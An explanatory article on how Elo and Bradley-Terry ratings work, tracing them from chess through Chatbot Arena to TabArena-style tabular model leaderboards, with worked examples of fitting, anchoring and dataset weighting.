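# Elo ratings for ranking machine-learning models across many datasets

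## What is an Elo rating, and how did it get from chess to model leaderboards?

An Elo rating estimates a competitor's strength using only wins, losses and draws against other competitors. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. People have since used it in football, tennis and many online games, and to compare machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from examples to predict something or to write text. Public tables that rank models, called leaderboards, now often have an Elo column where older ones had an average score.

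On some leaderboards, a model wins when a person votes for its answer over another model's. On others, the models make predictions on many datasets, and on each dataset a model beats every other model that had a higher error. The rating arithmetic is nearly the same in both cases, and it is easiest to follow in chess, where it began.

### Predicting a game, then correcting the rating

Nobody can watch a chess game and read a strength off the moves. Elo had only results to go on, and a result means little until one knows who the opponent was. His system therefore starts from a prediction. If player i has the rating Ri and player j has the rating Rj, then

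expected score of i = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so the expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. If draws are rare, one can simply read it as the chance of winning. (Elo's own version used the bell curve. The American federation later found that the formula above matched real results better, though in practice the two are close.)

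The formula uses only the gap between the two players' ratings. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, a lead of 200 to 0.76, and a lead of 400 to 0.91, which is odds of 10 to 1. The 400 in the formula is a choice of unit. Adding 1000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction, so a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it. In April 2018, for example, the American player Tatev Abrahamyan had two correct ratings, 2366 from FIDE and 2473 from the American federation.

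After the game comes the correction:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The organizer picks the constant K, which caps how far one game can move a rating. Suppose K is 32 and a player rated 1400 meets one rated 1200. The stronger player's expected score is 0.76. If that player wins, the actual score of 1 is 0.24 higher than expected, and the rating rises by about 7.7 points. If that player loses, the rating drops by about 24.3. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction, so the total stays fixed. A player whose rating is too low will win more often than the formula predicts, and will climb until the predictions are about right.

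An Elo update uses only the two players' current ratings and the result of their game, so nobody has to keep records of earlier games. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, which helped a great deal in 1960.

### Why the order of the games matters

Because Elo discards old games after updating the ratings, the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose two players both start at 1000 and play ten games at K = 32, winning five each. If player A wins the first five and player B the last five, A finishes at about 975 and B at about 1025. If B's wins come first, the two ratings swap. In both cases, the player with the more recent wins finishes about 50 points ahead despite the even record.

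This is sensible for chess players, because people improve with study and decline with age. Someone who lost five games and then won five has quite possibly got better. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026) models this by letting each player's skill change from one game to the next, for instance after training or an injury. The rating after each game then estimates a changing skill, so recent games should count more. How much more depends on K. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2400, on the theory that a veteran's strength changes slowly.

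Most machine-learning models don't change after training, so their skill stays the same from one game to the next. The order of their results therefore carries no information about skill, and any effect it has on the ratings is noise.

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) used simulation to measure how much the order of results affects Elo ratings. They generated 1,000 results between two imaginary models, started both at 1400, and ran the Elo updates. Then they ran the updates again with the same results in different orders. When the better model won 60% of the time or more, the ratings were stable. When it won only slightly more than half the time, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single pass through the results could leave the worse model on top. Higher values of K, which they varied from 1 to 64, made the single-pass rankings less reliable. The instability between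 close models is a problem for leaderboards, because those are the models people most want ranked.

Their remedy was to shuffle the results at least 100 times and average the ratings. Some benchmarks still do this. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), which rates AI systems that carry out language-model research, uses Elo updates with K = 32 and averages the final ratings over 4,000 random orders. Averaging removes most of the effect of the order, but one can calculate order-independent ratings directly.

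### Fitting all the games at once

The direct route, the Bradley–Terry model, is older than Elo's system. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same idea in the 1920s. Each competitor has one fixed strength, a positive number, and the odds that one beats another are the ratio of their strengths. A competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 with odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time.

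A computer finds the strengths by adjusting them until they make the actual results as probable as possible. This method is called maximum likelihood. The solution is easy to check by hand, because the number of wins the model predicts for each competitor over all its games should equal the number it actually won.

With only two competitors, if A beat B in 15 games out of 20, their strengths are in the ratio 3 to 1. If a third competitor, C, has played only B and lost three times out of four, the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1. The model therefore predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten, even though they have never played. Much of the method's appeal is that it can rank competitors that have never met. But it assumes that strength is a single quantity that carries over from one opponent to the next. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C beats A just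 as often, all three get identical ratings, and the table doesn't show who tends to beat whom.

A competitor's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its Bradley–Terry strength, plus a constant that puts the scale in a convenient range. Odds of 3 to 1 become a gap of 191 points, and odds of 10 to 1 become a gap of 400. After this conversion, the Bradley–Terry prediction is identical to Elo's formula. Readers can therefore interpret a gap on a leaderboard labeled "Elo", but they can't tell from the label whether the ratings come from updating after each game or from fitting all the games together.

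A joint fit uses every game at once, so the order of the games cannot affect it. *SocialGym* (2026), a benchmark in which language models play social games against one another, gives this as its first reason for preferring a Bradley–Terry fit to updates with a K. However, a joint fit cannot follow change, so a player who improved a lot during the period gets one rating somewhere in the middle. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes a similar tradeoff, in which ratings from running updates never settle, which helps when the strength they measure is changing and hurts when it isn't.

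### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the project that made Elo ratings familiar in AI, first calculated its ratings with updates and later switched to another method. It is a website where visitors compare large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. LMSYS, a research group with members from several universities, launched it in spring 2023. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two models side by side, and votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site hides the models' names until after the vote.

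Voting on pairs suited the problem because open-ended questions have no answer key, and people who can't agree on a marking scale can still say which of two answers they prefer. *Chatbot Arena*, the launch announcement by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), called for a ranking system that could handle many models without testing every pair heavily, place a new model after relatively few votes, and produce a single order. Elo ratings seemed to meet all three requirements. The first table covered nine models and about 4,700 votes, with the open model Vicuna-13B at the top with a rating of 1169.

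By December 2023, the project had collected more than 130,000 votes. In an update that month, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the team explained why it was no longer updating ratings game by game. The ratings had been unstable from the start. The team had tried to find a K small enough to keep them stable but large enough to let new models rise quickly, and had ended up averaging the ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. Averaging made the ratings more stable, but the team had also used the spread across the shuffles to measure uncertainty, and the resulting ranges were too wide.

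LMSYS had a record of every vote cast in the Arena, so it didn't need a method that works without the history. It could use a better one, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together. This method assumes that the models being ranked don't change, which was true of most of them. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss.

In LMSYS's own comparison, the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking, as one would expect once shuffling had averaged out the effect of vote order. The switch mainly improved the uncertainty ranges, which correctly became wider for new models with few votes.

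The assumption of fixed strength can fail, however, because companies can change a model that they run on their own servers without telling anyone. The Arena had been pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June 2023. When LMSYS separated them, the March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, a 49-point gap that means the March version would win about 57% of the time. LMSYS could not say whether voters really preferred the March version or whether the voters and the competing models had changed in the meantime, since the March version had left the site before many newer models arrived. LMSYS put it back online to collect fresh votes.

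Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the method in full in *Chatbot Arena*, by which time the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models. They explained the change by saying that Bradley–Terry strengths are better for statistical estimation. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, because votes on closely matched pairs are more informative. To compensate, the fit gives more weight to votes on pairs that were shown less often.

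The project has since become a company. Under the name LMArena, it raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Later that month it shortened its name to Arena. The ratings still come from a Bradley–Terry fit, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and only votes cast while the models' names are hidden count towards them.

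The text leaderboard of Arena (2026) for November 22 listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, 7 points ahead of the next model. Under Elo's formula, the leader should win about 51 votes in 100 against the runner-up. The model in 15th place, at 1,493, should win about 45 in 100 against the leader. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the Arena rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, still labels these scores with the old name, "ELO".

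### When a measured error decides the match

The Bradley–Terry model uses only pairs and the winner of each pair, so the winners can come from measurements as well as from human votes.

Much of machine learning has always measured models by their error on datasets. A dataset is a collection of cases with known answers, such as a table of bank customers that records whether each one repaid a loan. A model's error is its score on a dataset, expressed so that lower is better, such as the share of customers for whom it predicts the wrong answer. A benchmark is a set of datasets or other tasks used to test everybody's models in the same way. Because a model can memorize the cases it learned from, researchers test it on cases it has not seen. In cross-validation, they split each dataset into equal parts called folds, train the model on all but one fold, and measure its error on the remaining one.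 They repeat this until they have tested the model on every fold.

All this yields a grid of errors, one per model and dataset. The grid is hard to turn into a single ranking because errors on different datasets are in different units, such as dollars and percentages. Even two percentages may not be comparable, since a half-point difference can be a breakthrough on one dataset and luck on another.

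In *EPP*, Gosiewska, Bakała and colleagues (2019) proposed Elo-style ratings to get around this problem, and believed they were the first to use them for predictive models. They began with ROC AUC, a common score for yes-or-no predictions that measures how reliably a model ranks the "yes" cases above the "no" cases (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). In one data-science competition, the top two teams scored 0.618492 and 0.616913. We can't tell how much that difference of 0.001579 matters, or whether the same difference would matter more in another competition. Differences in Elo-style ratings instead give the odds that one model beats another, which mean the same thing in every competition.

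Their scheme treats each dataset as a tournament and each division of it into training and test cases as a round. Models play one another over the rounds, and the one with the higher AUC wins. A logistic regression, equivalent here to a Bradley–Terry fit, turns the wins into scores. The scores are on a natural-logarithm scale, so one unit of EPP is about 174 Elo points. The paper prints the chess formula with the two ratings reversed, which would make the weaker player the favourite, but the regression has them in the right order. The authors tested the scheme on four kinds of algorithm in 11 settings each, over 11 datasets with 20 splits apiece, which gave 9,680 measured AUCs.

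An invented example in the paper shows how counting wins can reverse a ranking based on average scores. One system scores 0.80 on all four folds of a dataset. Its rival scores 0.90 on the first and 0.78 on the other three. The rival has the higher mean, 0.81 against 0.80, but loses on three of the four folds. Gosiewska and colleagues take this as a point in favour of counting wins, since the first system is better more often. Someone who cares about the size of the rival's lead on the first fold could reasonably take it as a point in favour of averages.

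EPP gives a model a separate score on every dataset (484 scores in that experiment) and no overall rating. *Interpretable Meta-Measure for Model Performance* (Gosiewska, Woźnica and Biecek, 2020) tested the next version on 30 datasets, and that version also gave only per-dataset scores. A leaderboard needs one rating per model, which requires treating each comparison of two models on a dataset as a match.

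This is the arrangement in *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that made Elo ratings common for tabular models, which predict from tables of rows and columns. The researchers went through 1,053 datasets from earlier research, kept 51, and ran 16 models on them. They repeated 3-fold cross-validation several times on each dataset so that one lucky split would have little effect on the results. They credit Chatbot Arena as the source of their rating system.

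*Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) applies the same idea to 14 algorithms for recommending products or films, ranking them over 89 datasets. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, compares 29 models on single questions instead of datasets, which produces 633,252 wins and losses.

The formula is the same for errors as for votes, but the probability it gives has a different meaning. At the Arena, two models can be compared a thousand times, and the result varies with the questions and the voters. On a benchmark, the errors are already in the grid, so repeating a comparison on the same dataset would give the same winner, and the result varies only between datasets. TabArena sets a random forest with default settings, an older and dependable method, at 1000 points. A model at 1400 should have the lower error on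 about ten datasets for every one on which the random forest does better.

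## How is a table of benchmark results turned into Elo ratings?

To turn a table of errors into Elo ratings, a leaderboard's maintainers compare each pair of models on each dataset, count the one with the lower error as the winner, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. The fit is a standard statistical procedure, but many of the choices that affect the ratings come earlier, in selecting the datasets and running the models. TabArena documents those choices in detail, and many later papers copy them.

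### What goes into TabArena's grid

Erickson and colleagues wanted datasets that resemble real prediction problems. Two of them checked the 1,053 candidates by hand and dropped duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images or text, and datasets with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training rows. This removed some long-popular datasets. At least 16 of the candidates were pictures of handwritten digits or letters stored as tables, and other kinds of model have long since taken over that task. The researchers also required that a random split into training and test cases make sense for the task, which it doesn't if, for example, the goal is to predict next year from this year. Of the 119 datasets that passed every other check, 68 failed this one, which left 51.

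TabArena's 51 datasets range from 748 rows about blood donors to 150,000 rows about borrowers. TabArena measures error differently for each kind of task. The error is 1 minus ROC AUC for the 30 datasets with two categories to predict. It is log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most, for the 8 datasets with three or more categories. It is RMSE, roughly the size of a typical miss with large misses counting extra, for the 13 datasets where the model predicts a number. These errors can be in different units because the rating method only compares errors on the same dataset.

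TabArena launched with 16 models, ranging from k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar known cases, to neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the ones before. Choosing a model's settings well can matter as much as choosing the model, so TabArena lists most models three times. The default entry uses the standard settings. The tuned entry uses whichever of the default and 200 random configurations does best in cross-validation within the training data. The tuned and ensembled entry takes a weighted average of the predictions of several configurations. Fourteen models have all three entries. TabICL and TabDPT came with no tuning procedure and have only a default entry, which makes 44 entries in all.

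The three versions of a model can get very different ratings. LightGBM, a popular gradient-boosted tree model, was rated 1206 with its default settings, 1450 when tuned, and 1532 when tuned and ensembled. Someone who runs LightGBM with its default settings is using the version rated 1206, even if a chart of each model's best version shows 1532.

### From errors to matches

According to the launch paper, on each dataset TabArena first averages each entry's error over all the test folds, then compares every pair of entries. The entry with the lower average error scores 1 and the other scores 0. If the errors are exactly equal, each scores ½.

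Suppose three entries have errors of 0.110, 0.112 and 0.150 on a dataset. The first beats the other two, and the second beats the third. The first entry's narrow win over the second counts as much as its wide win over the third.

The 44 entries form 946 pairs, so the 51 datasets produce 48,246 matches. Ties are rare because measured errors have many decimal places. *TAFFY* (2026), which rates tabular models in much the same way, treats two accuracies as equal only if they differ by no more than a trillionth. In TabArena, ties also arise when a model can't run on a dataset, because the model is given the default random forest's result and so ties with the random forest.

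According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI on its own tabular models, the live TabArena leaderboard now fits its ratings to a separate match on every split of a dataset into training and test cases, without averaging first. *TILE* (2026), which used TabArena's code, reports a number of matches consistent with this. It has 303,345 matches for 36 methods and 100 datasets, whereas one match per pair of methods on each dataset would have given 63,000. The extra matches don't give a dataset more influence on the ratings, because each match's weight is reduced to keep the dataset's total weight the same.

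Now take three entries, A, B and C, and 15 datasets. Their errors put them in these orders:

| Order, best first | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 |
| A, C, B | 3 |
| B, A, C | 3 |
| B, C, A | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 |
| C, B, A | 1 |

A finishes ahead of B in the first, second and fifth rows, so it beats B 10–5. By the same count, B beats C 10–5 and A beats C 12–3. Each model plays 30 matches, of which A wins 22, B wins 15 and C wins 8.

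### From matches to strengths

Give the entries unknown strengths a, b and c. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats B with probability a/(a + b). The probability of all 45 results together, called the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of the single results:

L = [a/(a+b)]^10 × [b/(a+b)]^5 × [b/(b+c)]^10 × [c/(b+c)]^5 × [a/(a+c)]^12 × [c/(a+c)]^3

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make L as large as possible. With equal strengths, each entry has a one-half chance of winning any match, so L is one half to the 45th power. A rule that goes back to Zermelo improves on this and can be applied by hand. Each entry's new strength is its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents, where each opponent contributes the number of matches between the two entries divided by the sum of their current strengths. If all strengths start at 1, A's new strength is 22/(15/2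 + 15/2), or 1.47, while B's stays at 1 and C's drops to 0.53.

After the first round, the strengths are in the ratio 2.75 to 1.88 to 1. A second round gives 3.50 to 2.04 to 1, and a third gives 3.76 to 2.03 to 1. The ratio converges to 4 to 2 to 1, which makes the 45 results about 98 times as probable as equal strengths would.

If the strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, A should beat B in two out of three matches, or 10 of 15. B should beat C equally often, and A should beat C in four out of five matches, or 12 of 15. All three predictions match the results exactly.

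Real results never fit this well. If A had beaten C only 10–5, no set of strengths would reproduce all three scores, because if A beats B as often as B beats C, A should beat C more often still. The fit would then predict 9.2 wins for A over B and 10.8 over C, instead of 10 each, though the total of 20 would still be right. With 44 entries and 946 pairs, nearly every prediction is a compromise of this kind.

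### The same fit as a logistic regression

In practice, people leave the search to standard software for logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. They give the software a table, called the design matrix, with one row per match and one column per entry. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks language models by researchers' votes on their answers, describes the layout. A row has 1 in the column of the entry listed first, −1 in the column of the entry listed second, and 0 everywhere else. With the columns in the order A, B, C, a match that A won against B becomes

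row: (1, −1, 0), outcome: 1

If B had won, the row would be the same and the outcome 0. The software finds one number β for each column, the natural logarithm of that entry's strength, and the row turns into the difference βA − βB. The predicted probability that A wins is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(βB − βA))

which is a/(a + b) in another form. The software maximizes the logarithm of the likelihood, because sums are easier to handle than long products:

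log L = sum over matches of w × [s × log p + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

Here s is the first entry's score in the match, p is its predicted probability of winning, and w is the weight of the match.

Most logistic regression software accepts only outcomes of 0 and 1, so ties need special handling. evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, the tutorial for a software package that re-implements TabArena's method, enters a tied match twice at half weight, once as a win and once as a loss. Logistic regression also normally adds a constant, called the intercept, to every prediction. In this table, the intercept would be a bonus for being listed first, like the advantage of playing White in chess. The listing order means nothing on a benchmark, so *elo calculation*, a published script for this kind of fit, leaves the intercept out.

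### From strengths to ratings

The fit gives β values of 1.386 for A, 0.693 for B and 0 for C. Multiplying them by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, makes each factor of ten in the odds worth 400 points. This puts A 241 points above C and B 120 points above C. evaluma gets the same result by using ±ln 10 (about ±2.303) instead of ±1 in the design matrix and multiplying the fitted values by 400.

The last step is to shift all the ratings by the same amount until the anchor, TabArena's default random forest, has exactly 1000. *TAFFY* gives the whole conversion in one line, with RF for the random forest:

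rating of i = 1000 + (400/ln 10) × (βi − βRF)

If C is the default random forest, A is rated 1241, B 1120 and C 1000. If B were the anchor instead, A would be rated 1120, B 1000 and C 880.

### When a model wins every match

Suppose A beats B on all 15 datasets. The Elo model gives this result a probability of 24% if A's rating is 400 points higher than B's, 86% if it is 800 points higher, and 98.5% if it is 1200 points higher. The probability keeps rising as the lead grows, so the likelihood has no maximum and A has no finite rating relative to B.

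The same thing can happen to a group of entries. If the top five never lose to or tie with any of the others, the results may still determine their ratings relative to one another, but not the gap between them and the rest. Ratings are finite only if, however one divides the entries into two groups, each group has won or tied at least one comparison with the other. TabArena easily met this condition at launch. Even its last-placed entry, default k-nearest neighbours, had an average place of 42.8 out of 44, so it sometimes finished ahead of another entry.

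Programs still have to return a number, and they calculate it in different ways. *LightTAR* (2026), which rates 42 combinations of a model and a way of representing text, adds an L2 penalty to the fit. The penalty grows with the square of each β, so it pulls the ratings towards one another. This keeps the ratings finite but makes them depend partly on the penalty. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared β values, a 15–0 record gives A a lead of about 420 points. Doubling the penalty reduces the lead to about 330.

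When the logistic regression fails, such as when one model wins everything, evaluma falls back on game-by-game Elo updates with K = 32. At that K, a model that starts level with its opponent and wins 15 straight games leads by about 280 points. *elo calculation* uses no penalty and lets the solver take at most 1,000 steps, so a rating that kept growing would depend on where the solver stopped. If every row of its table has the same outcome, the script gives all the models the same starting rating, even if one of them won every match.

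When an entry has almost no losses, its rating depends mostly on a few matches and the software's settings, so none of these numbers measures A's lead.

### TabArena's ratings at launch and in November 2026

At launch, the 44 ratings stretched over more than 1,100 points:

| Entry | Rating at launch |
|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1569 |
| TabM, tuned and ensembled | 1552 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1532 |
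| CatBoost, default | 1432 |
| TabPFNv2, tuned and ensembled | 1414 |
| XGBoost, default | 1229 |
| Random forest, default | 1000 |
| Linear model, default | 856 |
| k-nearest neighbours, default | 456 |

RealMLP and TabM are neural networks, and CatBoost and XGBoost are gradient-boosted trees like LightGBM. RealMLP's lead over the random forest corresponds to odds of about 26 to 1, or a lower error on 49 of the 51 datasets. Erickson and colleagues declare in the paper that one of the benchmark's authors also helped create RealMLP and that others contributed to TabPFNv2. They chose the tuning settings for many of the models with those models' developers, which should at least keep competing models from scoring poorly because of careless setup.

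The first nine entries were all tuned, and most were also ensembled. CatBoost was the best default entry, in tenth place. TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a type of model that is trained once, usually on a very large number of artificial tables, and then makes predictions on a new table by reading its labelled rows, with no further training. At launch it could handle only 33 of the 51 datasets, and using the random forest's results for the other 18 lowered its rating. On the 33 datasets alone, it beat every other model by a wide margin.

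By November 2026, newer foundation models had taken the top places. *Seldon TFM family* reports that the official leaderboard of November 16 had 109 entries from 59 models on the same number of datasets, and that the top 12 were all default configurations. Seldon, Neuralk-AI's larger open model, came fourth with a rating of 1904. The three entries above it included LimiX-2-1016 at 1998 and Nvidia's Kumo-Tabular at 1971. Seldon-Mini, an eighth of Seldon's size, was seventh.

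The Elo ratings predict Seldon's results against two other entries closely, but slightly overestimate its win rates. Seldon is rated 94 points below LimiX-2-1016, so it should win about 37% of their matches, but it wins 32%. It should win about 40% of its matches against Kumo-Tabular and wins between 35% and 38%. These differences are possible because the ratings are also fitted to Seldon's matches against all the other entries.

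A lead of almost 1,000 points over the random forest means odds of about 300 to 1. The random forest hardly ever beats such a model directly, so most of the evidence for the size of the gap comes from entries ranked between them, which often lose to the leaders and often beat the random forest. The gaps are even larger on small subsets. Seldon's rating of 2433 on TabArena's 10 medium-sized classification datasets implies odds of roughly 3,800 to 1 against the random forest, but with 9 splits per dataset, the two have met only 90 times there. This is close to the case of the model that wins every match, so the last few hundred points of Seldon's rating mean very little.

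### Why ratings from two leaderboards don't compare

Most leaderboards of this kind place something at 1000, but they don't agree on what. BeyondArena, a larger benchmark from many of the same researchers, has 142 datasets and includes tasks where a random split would be wrong. Its anchor is the default XGBoost, a stronger model than TabArena's random forest. TabBench, Neuralk-AI's own benchmark, has no random forest at all, so the company sets the average rating of 12 outside models to 1000. *TILE* sets the average of all its methods to 1000. Seldon's rating therefore depends heavily on where one looks it up:

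| Leaderboard | What has a rating of 1000 | Seldon's rating |
|---|---|---|
| TabArena | Default random forest | 1904 |
| BeyondArena, random splits only | Default XGBoost | 1518 |
| TabBench-Bio | Default random forest | 1210 |
| TabBench | Average of 12 outside models | 1178 |

Subtracting a fixed number of points does not reliably convert Elo ratings from one benchmark's scale to another's. At TabArena's launch, the default XGBoost was rated 229 points above the random forest. Subtracting 229 from Seldon's 1904 gives 1675, which is still 157 points above its rating of 1518 on BeyondArena.

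Elo ratings from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable even when both give the same model the same fixed rating. Like TabArena, TabBench-Bio, a benchmark of biomedical tables run by a separate group, sets the default random forest at 1000, but its top model, Kumo-Tabular, has a rating of only 1240. Models get at most 100 training rows per dataset, so the better ones have less chance to outperform the random forest. A rating of 1210 ranked third on TabBench-Bio, but at TabArena's launch it would have been about level with default LightGBM.

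Even within TabArena, the choice of datasets changes the gaps between ratings. Early leaderboard files in Lennart Purucker's *New LBs* cover only the 38 classification datasets, with the same anchor and almost the same entries as the launch table. The default linear model is rated 951 on those datasets and 856 on all 51. Setting the random forest to 1000 fixes only its own rating, and every other rating still depends on the datasets and the other entries. *Thinking in Depth* (2026), which reports ratings on three benchmarks, therefore warns that the values are not calibrated across benchmarks.

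### Where else people use the method

Researchers who build tabular models now commonly report progress in TabArena ratings. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a successor of TabPFNv2, reuses the official evaluation code, with the random forest set at 1000. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses Elo points to judge whether extra computing is worthwhile. Combining predictions from many configurations of TabPFN-3 gained 67 points and took about 248 hours on a graphics processor. Also adapting the model to each dataset raised the gain to 93 points and took about 253 hours. Switching to TabFM, a larger model from Google, gave a higher rating than either and took 19 hours. The paper's own run of TabICLv2 was rated about 9 points away from the published entry, which suggests that differences this small may not be meaningful.

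evaluma's tutorial also applies the method to 14 pretrained models that interpret images and measurements of the Earth's surface, compared across 19 datasets. The ratings run from 787 to 1174, a much narrower range than TabArena's. TabBench-Bio applies the method to biomedical tables, which may have thousands of measurements for only a few dozen patients.

Some benchmarks report Elo ratings without using the joint fit. One of the three benchmarks in *Thinking in Depth* averages its ratings over 30 random orders of the datasets, much as Chatbot Arena once did with its votes.

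## What does it mean that every dataset counts equally?

Every dataset has the same weight on an Elo leaderboard because every dataset produces the same number of matches. If every entry has a score on every dataset, M entries play M(M−1)/2 matches per dataset. At TabArena's launch, the 44 entries played 946 matches on a blood-donor dataset with 748 rows and 946 on a borrower dataset with 150,000 rows. Each of the 51 datasets therefore had about 2% of the total weight.

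The difficulty of a dataset makes no difference either. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced BeyondArena, re-examined TabArena's datasets and dropped the dataset anneal because every model reached perfect accuracy on it. TabArena measures error on anneal by log loss, so small differences in the models' confidence still produce winners and losers. The 946 matches on anneal count as much as any others, however narrow or lucky the wins.

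### Why not average the errors?

Averaging each model's errors would be simpler, but the errors are in different units. Suppose two models have these errors on three datasets:

| Dataset | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment (1 minus ROC AUC) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Type of customer (log loss) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| House prices (RMSE) | $60,000 | $59,900 |

Model B has the lower average, by about 33, because it is $100 better on houses worth far more than that. If the prices were in millions of dollars, the last row would read 0.0600 and 0.0599, and model A would have the lower average, 0.22 against 0.39, even though the models hadn't changed. Model A wins the matches 2–1 whichever unit is used.

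Using the same unit everywhere doesn't fully solve the problem, because scores vary more on some datasets than on others. evaluma's tutorial has an invented example with four models and seven datasets, all scored from 0 to 1. Model A scores about 0.97 on two datasets where the others score below 0.1, and about 0.50 on the remaining five, where all the others beat it. Those two datasets give it the highest mean, 0.633, but it comes third in the Elo ranking, with 842 points against 1312 for model B, which wins the other five.

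Someone who needs a model for tables like those two should still pick model A. Equal weighting only prevents a dataset from gaining extra influence through its unit or the spread of its scores.

### Keeping the weights equal when results are missing

Datasets have different numbers of matches when some models can't run on all of them. Four of TabArena's 44 launch entries, three for TabPFNv2 and one for TabICL, couldn't handle some of the larger datasets. With only the other 40 entries, a dataset has 780 matches instead of 946, so it would lose 18% of its weight just because fewer models could run on it.

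To prevent this, the software can give each dataset a total weight of 1 and divide it among the matches on that dataset. Each match then enters the log-likelihood with the weight

w = 1 / (number of matches on that dataset)

This makes w equal to 1/946 on a dataset with all 44 entries and 1/780 on one with 40. When researchers have run the models several times on a dataset, evaluma applies the same rule. With three runs, each pair of models has three matches, each with a third of the weight.

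Because every dataset counts equally, a single match counts for more on a dataset where fewer models ran. If only two models had run on a dataset, their one match would weigh as much as all 946 matches on a complete one. This matters little when a dataset has 40 of 44 entries, but in a grid with many gaps, a few comparisons could carry a lot of weight.

### Datasets or splits?

A benchmark can also count each split of a dataset into training and test cases as a separate contest. Erickson and colleagues used 30 splits for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and 9 for the others. Luck affects results more on small datasets, so they need more repetition. If every split had the same weight, a small dataset would count 3.3 times as much as a larger one:

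| Datasets | Number | Splits each | Share of weight if datasets count equally | Share of weight if splits count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,500 rows | 17 | 30 | 33% | 62.5% |
| 2,500 rows or more | 34 | 9 | 67% | 37.5% |

A precaution against noise would have given small tables more weight, which would also have favoured particular models. For example, TabPFNv2 could run on all 17 small datasets, and the datasets within its limits would have had 80% of the weight instead of 65%.

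TabArena originally averaged results over a dataset's splits, and now counts each split as a match with reduced weight. Both methods use every split and count datasets equally, but they give different scores when the splits disagree. A model with the lower error on 20 of 30 splits now gets two thirds of a win, whereas before it usually got a whole one. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the company Prior Labs on its own model, similarly calculates win rates as the share of splits won, with datasets weighted equally.

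In *MITRA*, Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) tested Mitra, Amazon's tabular foundation model, on benchmarks with ten folds per dataset. They reported uncertainty ranges of only 4 points either way, compared with about 25 at TabArena's launch, which suggests that they counted each fold as a separate match. Since every dataset had ten folds, the datasets would still have had equal weights. But counting this way treats ten folds of one dataset as ten independent pieces of evidence, when they mostly show the same thing about the same table.

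### Choosing the datasets sets the weights

If all datasets in a benchmark count equally, each kind of problem counts in proportion to its number of datasets. TabArena has 38 classification datasets, where the model predicts a category, and 13 regression datasets, where it predicts a number, so classification has 75% of the weight. This is because the researchers found more classification datasets that met their criteria, not because anyone decided that classification is three times as important as regression. In *Seldon TFM family*, Seldon is third on classification, fifth on regression and fourth overall.

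The mix also matters within classification. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *OrionMoE-v1.0*, recalculated the ratings within subsets of the 38 datasets, dividing them by the number of categories and by how evenly the cases are spread among the categories. In a dataset about fraud, for instance, almost all cases may be honest transactions. These are their ratings for four of the foundation models:

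| Datasets (number) | Kumo-Tabular | LimiX-2 | TabPFN-3.5 | TabFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classification (38) | 1795 | 1769 | 1677 | 1583 |
| Two categories (30) | 1777 | 1761 | 1692 | 1646 |
| Three or more categories (8) | 1946 | 1862 | 1672 | 1433 |
| Balanced (10) | 1743 | 1794 | 1674 | 1601 |
| Imbalanced (16) | 1848 | 1855 | 1750 | 1795 |
| Extremely imbalanced (12) | 1905 | 1747 | 1685 | 1446 |

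Ratings should be compared only within a row, because each row comes from a separate fit. Kumo-Tabular leads LimiX-2 by 26 points on all 38 datasets, but trails it on the balanced and the imbalanced ones. Its overall lead comes from the 12 extremely imbalanced datasets, where it is 158 points ahead. With fewer extremely imbalanced datasets, LimiX-2 might well have ranked first. TabFM is above TabPFN-3.5 on the imbalanced datasets, but 239 points below it on the datasets with three or more categories. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the subsets are small.

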